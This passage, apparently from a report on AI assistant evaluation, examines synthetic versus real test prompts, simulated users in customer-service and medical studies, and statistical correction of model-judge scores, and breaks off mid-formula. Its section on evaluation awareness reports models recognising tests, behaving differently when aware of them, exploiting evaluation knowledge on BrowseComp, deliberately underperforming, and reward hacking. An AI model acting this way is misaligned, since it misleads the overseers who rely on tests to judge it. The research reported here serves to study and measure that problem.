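A τ of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the first experiment, four systems used the same language model and differed only in how much text they retrieved. The average τ was 0.84 for one measure of answer quality and 0.67 for two others. Four systems form six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that one pair changed places.

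In the second experiment, the systems retrieved text in the same way but used different language models. The rankings often disagreed, and τ was negative in some cases. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, which affects models with different styles differently. GPT-4o also wrote the synthetic questions and was one of the models tested. With about 100 questions per dataset and at most five systems, the study is too small to show how often such reversals happen. But this experiment is still the relevant one for A and B, because a benchmark of assistants compares language models.

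### How the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and each prompt is either detailed or terse. Of the 500 synthetic prompts, 400 (80%) are detailed, compared with only 30% of real requests.

| | Success on detailed requests | Success on terse requests | Score with 80% detailed (test) | Score with 30% detailed (real use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
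| B | 70.0% | 47.5% | 65.5% | 54.3% |

On the test, A scores 0.80 × 75 + 0.20 × 30 = 66.0 and B scores 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 47.5 = 65.5. With the real mix, B leads by almost 11 points. A comes first only if more than 77.8% of the requests are detailed, so the published ranking would have reversed if the test's makers had chosen 75% instead of 80%.

If testers know the real mix, they can correct for it without running the test again. They calculate a success rate *s*ₖ for each kind of request *k* and weight it by that kind's share *w*ₖ of real requests:

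reweighted score = Σₖ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ.

This is the same as weighting each test prompt by its kind's share of real requests divided by its share of the test. Each detailed prompt counts as 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 prompts and each terse one as 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. Because 70% of the result now depends on only 100 prompts, the standard error of A's score rises from 2.1 to 3.3 points. B's lead has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points if the two assistants' results on each prompt are unrelated, and usually less if they do worse on the same prompts. The test therefore probably has enough terse prompts to show that B is better on the real mix, but not enough to show by how much.

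Reweighting assumes that, within each kind, test prompts are representative of real ones. This assumption can fail. In the encyclopedia study, the synthetic keyword queries were about as long as the real ones, so weighting by length would have left most of the difference in HyDE's advantage uncorrected. Weighting by topic would not have removed the drop in the Warsaw study either.

The formula also can't correct for kinds of request that are missing from the test, because there are no results to weight. In Warsaw, 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, but none of the generated ones were. If a missing kind makes up a share *m* of real requests and the system succeeds on a share *S* of the rest, its overall success rate could be anywhere from (1 − *m*)*S* to (1 − *m*)*S* + *m*. With *m* at 7.5%, this range is 7.5 percentage points wide, or 15 times A's published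 lead over B.

### Whose requests do real-prompt collections contain?

Testers can use prompts from real users instead of inventing them. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to share what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from the website behind Chatbot Arena. WildBench uses 1,024 challenging tasks selected from such conversations.

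People with confidential work have good reason to avoid websites that collect conversations, and the resulting collections don't include conversations inside companies' private systems. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena came to compare models, so some of their requests were probably riddles they already knew the answers to. WildBench takes its tasks from real users but selects for difficulty, so the tasks don't represent those users' usual requests.

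Companies that run assistants have better data, but even that is incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats and conversations from OpenAI staff, Enterprise customers, the API and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file, so a test built from this data would be a poor measure of how well an assistant reads a contract that a user uploads.

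The mix of real requests also differs between products. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use classed about 4% of messages as programming, while Anthropic's Economic Index of the same year classed over a third of Claude conversations as computing and mathematical tasks. The two companies used different categories, but a benchmark that matched one assistant's share of coding requests would not match the other's.

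One advantage of synthetic prompts over real ones is that testers can publish them in full without exposing anyone's private information. Real requests can contain names, diagnoses and family quarrels. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information and published only aggregate results, which protects users but prevents outsiders from inspecting the prompts.

The other advantage is that testers can write prompts for rare and dangerous situations. Williams and colleagues found one kind of misbehaviour in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. At that rate, only about one in six random samples of 500 real conversations would contain a single case or more. Testers can't wait for enough requests for help with a poison, or messages from people in danger, to appear by chance. A test made up of such cases shows how an assistant handles them, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter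 a failure.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness can refer to a model's ability to recognise a test or to its tendency to say it is being tested. The two need different measurements. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls them prompted and unprompted evaluation awareness.

To measure how well models can tell tests from real use, researchers show a model transcripts and ask which come from tests. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUROC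 was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

Li and colleagues updated the method and tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, with the questions chosen to suit that model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

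Some of the questions are about traits that generation gives to prompts. One is whether the interaction developed naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone. Another is whether the requester already seems to know what a good answer would look like. A prompt generated from a document could easily look synthetic by both measures.

These scores may partly reflect other differences between the transcripts. About three quarters of the test transcripts were chats, many of them short questions and answers, while 44% of the real ones were agent sessions, mostly coding. A model could do well by learning that quiz questions usually come from tests. All the judging models also rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote the answers explained 11.25% of the variance in scores for real transcripts. Li and colleagues only partly correct for this.

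Asking a model whether a prompt is a test also suggests a possibility that the model might not have raised on its own. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) instead looked for signs of awareness in the internal activations of six open-weight models, without asking them. It found a direction that separates WildChat prompts from benchmark prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

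The same models rarely mentioned a test. They answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, three times each, and GPT-5.4 checked the outputs for signs of test awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed none, and at most 0.2% showed explicit awareness. GPT-5.4 was told to choose the lower category when in doubt, so the true rates of awareness may be somewhat higher. The internal signal hardly predicted which prompts led a model to mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model.

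So a model can process test prompts and real ones differently even when its output doesn't mention a difference. The activations may partly reflect subject and wording, which differ between WildChat and MASK prompts, so they don't necessarily show that the model has classified the test prompts as tests.

System cards, the reports companies publish with new models, contain much higher rates for some tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to formally assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview for the point that a model may recognise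 a test without mentioning it.

These high rates come from tests of safety and alignment, which often stage dramatic situations. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if every detail were realistic. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recognise a synthetic request for a travel blog post.

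### Does recognising a test change the answer?

A model that recognises every test may still answer as it would for a user. To show that recognising a test changes a model's answers, researchers need to vary whether the model takes the prompt to be a test while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, which is difficult.

Several studies have found that models refuse harmful requests more often when their reasoning mentions a test. This correlation is weak evidence that the mention causes the refusal, because a prompt that looks like a crude trap may trigger both. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tested the effect of removing the mention, using reasoning in which Qwen 3 32B had mentioned a safety test. The model continued that reasoning either with the sentence kept or from the point just before it.

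| | Continuations | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept, no further mention of a test | 16,545 | 75.1% |
| Sentence kept, another mention | 2,825 | 71.7% |
| Sentence removed, no further mention | 5,955 | 67.2% |
| Sentence removed, another mention | 13,414 | 76.3% |

Among continuations that don't mention a test again, keeping the sentence seems to raise refusals by almost eight percentage points. But the model determined which continuations fell into these groups, and the groups may differ in other ways. Over all continuations, the refusal rate was 74.6% with the sentence and 73.5% without it. This difference also doesn't settle whether the sentence affects refusals, because the model mentioned a test again in 69% of the cases where the researchers had removed the sentence. The paper draws no causal conclusion from these figures.

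Other researchers use steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly. Shifting the activations away from those the model has in tests can make it refuse less often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 among the sources reporting that such interventions change safety-related behaviour. But an intervention that reduces a model's awareness of being tested may also act on refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in one open model. Suppressing the neurons linked to statements about being tested also reduced refusals in responses that contained no such statements, and the statements accounted for only a small part of the drop in refusals.

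Most of this evidence is about refusing harmful requests, while a general benchmark mainly tests whether answers are useful and correct. Recognizing a test can matter on general benchmarks too. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and the web-browsing benchmark BrowseComp as a case of a model exploiting its knowledge that it was being evaluated. Models may also deliberately underperform on some tests. None of these studies measures whether an assistant writes a better answer to an ordinary question because it suspects a test.

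Even a small effect could matter for a close ranking. If A, but not B, recognised half of the test prompts and this raised its success rate on those prompts by one percentage point, A's overall success rate would rise by half a point, which is its entire lead.

### Tests built from real traffic

Test prompts taken from real conversations can resemble users' requests more closely and contain fewer clues that they are a test. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and have a new model write the next answer. A model judge then checks these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Once the new model is public, the researchers compare the rates of misbehaviour they predicted from these answers with the actual rates.

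A test on several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series compared two ways of predicting changes in how often models misbehave. One was a simulation using a representative sample of real people's prompts. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 54%. Since both methods used real prompts, the simulation's advantage probably comes largely from sampling representatively instead of selecting difficult cases. Models also showed awareness of being tested about as often in the simulation as in actual use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

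For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were not more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they were better for most of the categories that changed substantially. The worst error was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to train it. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than to changes in what users asked.

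Researchers outside the company can use WildChat in place of private traffic. Williams and colleagues found that this gave weaker but still informative predictions. In principle, benchmark makers could also use public conversations to compare A and B, by having both assistants continue the same sample and grading the answers for quality. They would still need a good judge, and the result would apply to the people whose conversations are in the collection.

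Parts of each conversation also still come from the old model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real conversations with newly generated ones, but how test-like the conversations seemed still depended on which model had originally been used. The method also stops after one new answer, so it can't show how the user would have replied. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates of misbehaviour. But only a test over several turns can show whether an assistant asks the tenant for the missing address and what happens when she replies.

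## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

Simulated users let testers grade whole conversations, but the results can differ a lot from results with real people. On one set of customer-service tasks, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. In a medical study, simulated patients did better than people, and their results were little help in predicting which cases people would find hard. Simulation is better for finding failures than for predicting how well an assistant will serve its users.

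### How a simulated user works

Fixed prompts can test only an assistant's first answer and its answers to follow-ups that make sense whatever it said first. MT-Bench could include a request for every model to rewrite its travel post about Hawaii because the request didn't depend on what the post said. But if one assistant asks the tenant who wants her deposit back whether she has given the landlord her new address, and another tells her to wait 30 days, no single reply fits both.

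A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to the assistant and answers each of the assistant's messages. Testers give it a goal (get the deposit back), often a persona (a nurse who has just moved) and some facts that the assistant can't see (she hasn't supplied an address). They also give it a stopping rule, such as ending when the assistant has told her what to do next. A judge or a program then scores the conversation or its result.

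τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service agents, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of this kind. The simulated customer might have to return an air purifier, while the agent follows the company's policies and uses tools to change orders in a database. As Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation*, a program passes the agent only if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information. Since no model judge grades the result, τ-bench is a good place to study the effect of the simulated customer alone.

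### People in place of the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 tasks with people as the customers. Their 451 participants in the United States read a task's instructions, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and typed a stop command when they thought the task was finished. Three people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

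The simulated customers wrote differently from people. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 names, numbers or other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. In the air purifier task, the human customer answered a request for his details with just a name and a postcode, couldn't say which order he meant, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

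These habits make the agent's work easier. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most of the general-purpose simulators. The rate was lower with the four simulators trained specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' difficulty in following the task instructions.

The researchers combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one the agent's success rate and one ratings of the conversation. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the models, at 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not always better simulators, as the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7.

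The single index hides an important exception. To compare success rates, the researchers sorted tasks into difficulty levels and calculated

calibration error = Σ*_b* *w_b* |simulated success rate − human success rate|,

where *w_b* is the share of tasks at level *b*. Different groups of people had an average error of 8.1 percentage points when compared with each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same error, although its index was only 60.3. GPT-3.5's error was 33.9 points. A simulator can therefore write quite unlike a customer and still produce roughly the right success rates, although the best of 31 simulators probably looks a little better than it is.

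Telling a simulated user to copy human habits may not make it a better substitute for real people. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of messages with polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the model expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

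The human conversations are also an imperfect standard, because participants were playing a role. A customer with a real booking might know it better or be less patient. The researchers also kept only the conversations that passed a check by GPT-5. In a test of this filter, GPT-5 rejected 6 of 40 conversations that a researcher had found acceptable. If it rejected more of the careless or confused ones, real customers may be even harder to serve than the participants were.

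### Which tasks and users the simulation gets wrong

Seshadri and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o five times on every τ-bench retail task with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50%. They then tested the agent on the same tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as the customers. With American participants, it succeeded 45.2% of the time.

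The difference is about 5 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of the first gap is probably chance, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance doesn't easily explain the second gap, but that gap is based on only three tasks.

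A simulated success rate can also be wrong for some groups of users. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were not statistically significant.

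The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. In the conversations with people, they blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulated customers, those figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. Some of the customers' mistakes may have come from misreading the instructions they had to act out, which real customers don't have. But a developer who sees only simulated failures could spend too much time on the agent's use of tools and too little on helping confused customers.

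The choice of simulator can change the result of a close comparison. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If assistants A and B had been tested with different simulators, that difference alone could have produced a gap of 8.9 points, almost 18 times A's half-point lead.

### What the program and the customers thought of the result

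After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed. In 33% of the conversations that the program passed, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. They were therefore no more likely to report success in conversations the program passed than in those it failed. They also rated the agent's efficiency and overall performance nearly the same in both groups.

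This doesn't mean the program was usually wrong. An agent can tell a customer it has made a refund but send the money to the wrong card, and the customer, who can't see the database, will report success. The program may also be right to pass an agent that refuses a request because of company policy. It passed 81% of the conversations in which participants gave policy as the reason for failure. But the program may have failed some reasonable solutions because it accepts only one final state. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that audits have found faulty tasks and scoring rules in τ-bench.

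When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey about the agent's conversations with people, its answers were a poor substitute for the customers' own. On a three-level question about whether the agent felt human, its average answer was 1.11 levels higher than people's. Its answers about using the agent again were 0.83 levels more positive on a five-level scale, but it was slightly less likely to rate the task as successful. Checking a judge against outside raters, as is usual, would not necessarily reveal such errors, because outside raters haven't dealt with the agent either.

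### People who asked a model about their symptoms

A correct answer helps only if the user provides the necessary facts and then recognises the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each case.

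Participants imagined that they were the patient. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

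| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People in the control group | more often than people using a model | about as often as people using a model |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, about 47% of those without one did.

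The conversations failed because users often left out important facts and often didn't act on a correct suggestion. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of these. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% to 73.2% of the time, about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

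The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked the second user how the headache began.

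Exam scores did little to predict these problems. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The models' scores when working alone also didn't predict how they would compare in conversation. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when it worked alone (90.8%) and most often in conversations (73.2%), though margins of error of about six points make its lead in conversations uncertain. Its users nevertheless named the fewest relevant conditions on average.

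The simulated patients received the same case descriptions as the people, with instructions to use plain language, keep their messages short and not invent symptoms. They varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none. The researchers also checked whether cases that were easier for simulated patients were easier for people. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point rise in the simulated success rate went with a 10-point rise in the human rate. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for identifying relevant conditions.

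These slopes are imprecise because they come from ten cases per model, and the study tried only one simulated patient. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit.

### Simulated survey respondents

Companies also use language models to predict how people would answer a survey. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared such predictions with real answers to ten questions about American social attitudes and 16 about values in 63 countries. Four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted each person's answers from details such as age, sex and education.

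The researchers compared the models with simple statistical methods, which they fitted to half of the respondents and tested on the other half. The main one was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar details. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and a logistic regression 62.2%, while the best language model matched the table. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the models' single answers 17.0% to 24.9%. The table had the advantage of using real answers to the same questions, so a team without survey data couldn't build one.

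The models were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, particularly when they gave a probability for each option. But they exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' predictions.

A team that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the group with the strongest view would have picked the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of these mistakes would matter little because the groups hardly differ. However, in 28% of the international comparisons, Sonnet also showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 or less. For example, on whether the government should provide for everyone, real people with different levels of education differed by under 5 points and simulated ones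 by 74, so a campaign designed around that split would be wasted effort.

The survey results are only indirect evidence about conversations. A survey respondent just states an opinion, while a simulated customer has a goal, the facts of the case and an assistant to react to. The results matter most when testers use personas to check whether an assistant serves different groups equally well, such as older and younger people. If the simulator stereotypes people by age, the test could show a gap in service that doesn't exist.

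### Evidence about what happened to users

The best evidence for a judge's score would come from comparing it with what happens to real users. For example, researchers could randomly assign tenants to assistant A or B and count how many in each group got their deposits back. There seems to be little published evidence of this kind. The Oxford study comes close because it assigned models at random and measured what people decided, but the illnesses were imaginary and the scores did not come from a model judge. It therefore tests whether good answers help users, but does not show whether a model judge can recognise those answers.

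Bean and colleagues also cite two studies of professionals. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the professionals who used it, so its own score was a poor guide to how much it would help them.

Data from deployed assistants could fill part of this gap, but they need careful interpretation. In their work on ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with actual ones, but didn't measure what happened to users afterwards. A company can also count how often users repeat a question, but if the tenant stops asking about her deposit, she may have either got it back or given up.

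### When a developer can rely on simulation

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and some would be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues needed 451 people for 495 conversations with one agent, while their 31 simulators produced at least 5,100 conversations. A simulated patient can also repeat the same case after every change to an assistant. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reports that its simulated patient gave more stable scores between rounds than human participants did. The drawback of such stability is that simulated patients may lack the variety of real ones, as they did in the Oxford study.

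Simulation is especially valuable where a mistake could hurt someone. *MentalHospital* (2026) used a virtual psychiatric setting to evaluate 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts without exposing patients to an unproven assistant. Simulated tests like this can reveal a model's weaknesses. On five objective measures, the trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than the strongest specialised medical model, and the experts 37 points higher.

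Developers need the least evidence that simulated users behave like real ones when they use a simulation to find failures. If an assistant tells a simulated patient with signs of a brain haemorrhage to lie down, a doctor can see from the transcript that the advice is dangerous. The failure is relevant if a real person could plausibly have sent the patient's messages. A simulation that finds no failures is much weaker evidence of how the assistant will perform with real patients, who may leave out more information than simulated ones.

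Simulated users may also help compare two versions of a product. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which simulated users detected usability improvements between versions of an interface. To use a simulator to choose between two assistants, a developer would have to show that it ranks assistants in the same order as people do. Neither study of τ-bench tested this, because people in each study talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

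Such a check can confirm only fairly large differences. If both assistants succeed about 64% of the time, 495 independent human conversations with each would give a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between their success rates. Confirming a half-point lead would take about 71,000 conversations with each assistant.

A developer who wants to publish a success rate from simulated users has to show that the simulator reproduces the rate found with real users, on easy and hard tasks and for each group of intended users. This test needs conversations that weren't used to tune the simulator. A simulator that passes may still be inaccurate for another kind of task or a new agent.

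For medical advice, Bean and colleagues want developers to test with a varied group of real users before any release. They recommend starting with invented cases, which put nobody at risk, and moving to more realistic conditions only when the assistant succeeds.

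## Can a small set of human labels correct the judge's scores?

A few hundred human labels can remove much of a judge's systematic error from a score, and for assistants A and B they could reverse the published order. Each assistant needs its own labels, because applying the same error rates to both would leave the wrong one in first place. Using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by less than one might hope, and any mistakes in those labels carry over into the corrected score.

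### From two error rates to a corrected score

Suppose the 500 test prompts are representative of what users ask, so only the judge's errors matter. Let *t* be an assistant's true quality, the share of its answers that careful human graders would accept. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good answers it accepts. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad answers it rejects.

The judge accepts a share *q*₁ of the good answers and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

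*p* = *q*₁*t* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *t*).

Solving for *t* gives the corrected score:

*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for model judges. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test.

Suppose human labels show that the judge has the same sensitivity for A and B but is more lenient towards A's bad answers.

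| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Corrected score | 0.36 / 0.6 = 60% | 0.455 / 0.7 = 65% |

B is actually 5 points better. A has 200 bad answers, of which the judge accepts 60, while B has 175, of which it accepts 35. The 25 extra bad answers the judge accepts from A are enough to hide B's 25 extra good answers. The judge might accept more of A's bad answers because they are better formatted, for example, or sound more confident.

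The divisor, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, measures the judge's discrimination, which is how much more often it accepts a good answer than a bad one. It is 1 for a perfect judge. If it is 0, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, and no formula can recover the quality from its score.

A judge's errors can raise or lower an assistant's raw score. With the error rates for A, the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects when the true quality is 75%. The raw score is too high below that point and too low above it.

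### Why A and B need separate error rates

Testers could use fewer labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every assistant. If they pooled the labels for A and B, they would find a specificity of about 0.75. The corrected scores would be 63.1% for A and 62.3% for B, so the correction would widen A's lead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why. With shared error rates, most of the terms cancel when one corrected score is subtracted from the other:

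*t*_A − *t*_B = (*p*_A − *p*_B) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

For any judge that is better than chance but not perfect, the divisor is between 0 and 1. Correcting both raw scores with the same rates therefore widens the gap between them but never changes which score is higher.

Fiedler found a real case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. According to the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judges' raw scores put Qwen ahead by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers increased this false lead to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. One judge, Mistral Large, recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

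Separate labels for each model did not fully solve the problem. With these labels, the same formula gave an interval for Mistral Large from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. Another method, prediction-powered inference, put the right model first but overstated its lead at about 13 to 15 points. That method relies mostly on the labelled answers when a judge is this weak, so the excess may partly reflect which questions happened to be labelled.

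Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's discrimination for each model and the difference between models, with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared rates, but a small or uncertain difference doesn't show that shared rates are safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in discrimination was not statistically significant. Shared rates still gave Qwen leads of 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero.

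Labelling 200 answers from each assistant would also be too few to reliably detect the difference in the judge's specificity between A and B. About 80 of A's answers and 70 of B's would be bad, so the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point difference itself.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It measures the judge's average error on a human-labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's score:

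estimate = judge's score on the unlabelled answers − (judge's score on the labelled sample − human score on the labelled sample).

Suppose people and the judge both grade 200 more answers from A. If people accept 60% of them and the judge accepts 66%, the judge's rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from the judge's 66% on the original 500 answers gives a corrected rate of 60%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. For *n* answers graded only by the judge and *m* graded by people as well, it is

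*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + [*d* − (*p* − *t*)²]/*m*,

where *d* = *t*(1 − *q*₁) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*₀) is the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree. The first term comes from the choice of the 500 answers, and the second from uncertainty about the judge's average error.

For A, *d* is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the variance is 0.2244/500 + 0.1764/200 = 0.00133. This gives a standard error of 3.65 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 7.2 points either way. Using only the 200 human labels gives a variance of 0.6 × 0.4/200 = 0.0012 and an interval of 6.8 points either way. Adding the 500 verdicts makes the estimate less precise because the method gives full weight to a judge that is often wrong.

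A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the judge less weight:

estimate = human score on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled answers − judge's score on the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of the labelled answers but only 66% of the others. The labelled sample probably has a higher share of good answers than the rest, so the human score should be lowered, but by less than 4 points because the judge makes mistakes. The best λ for A is 0.46, which lowers the estimate by 1.8 points.

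With the best λ, the variance simplifies to

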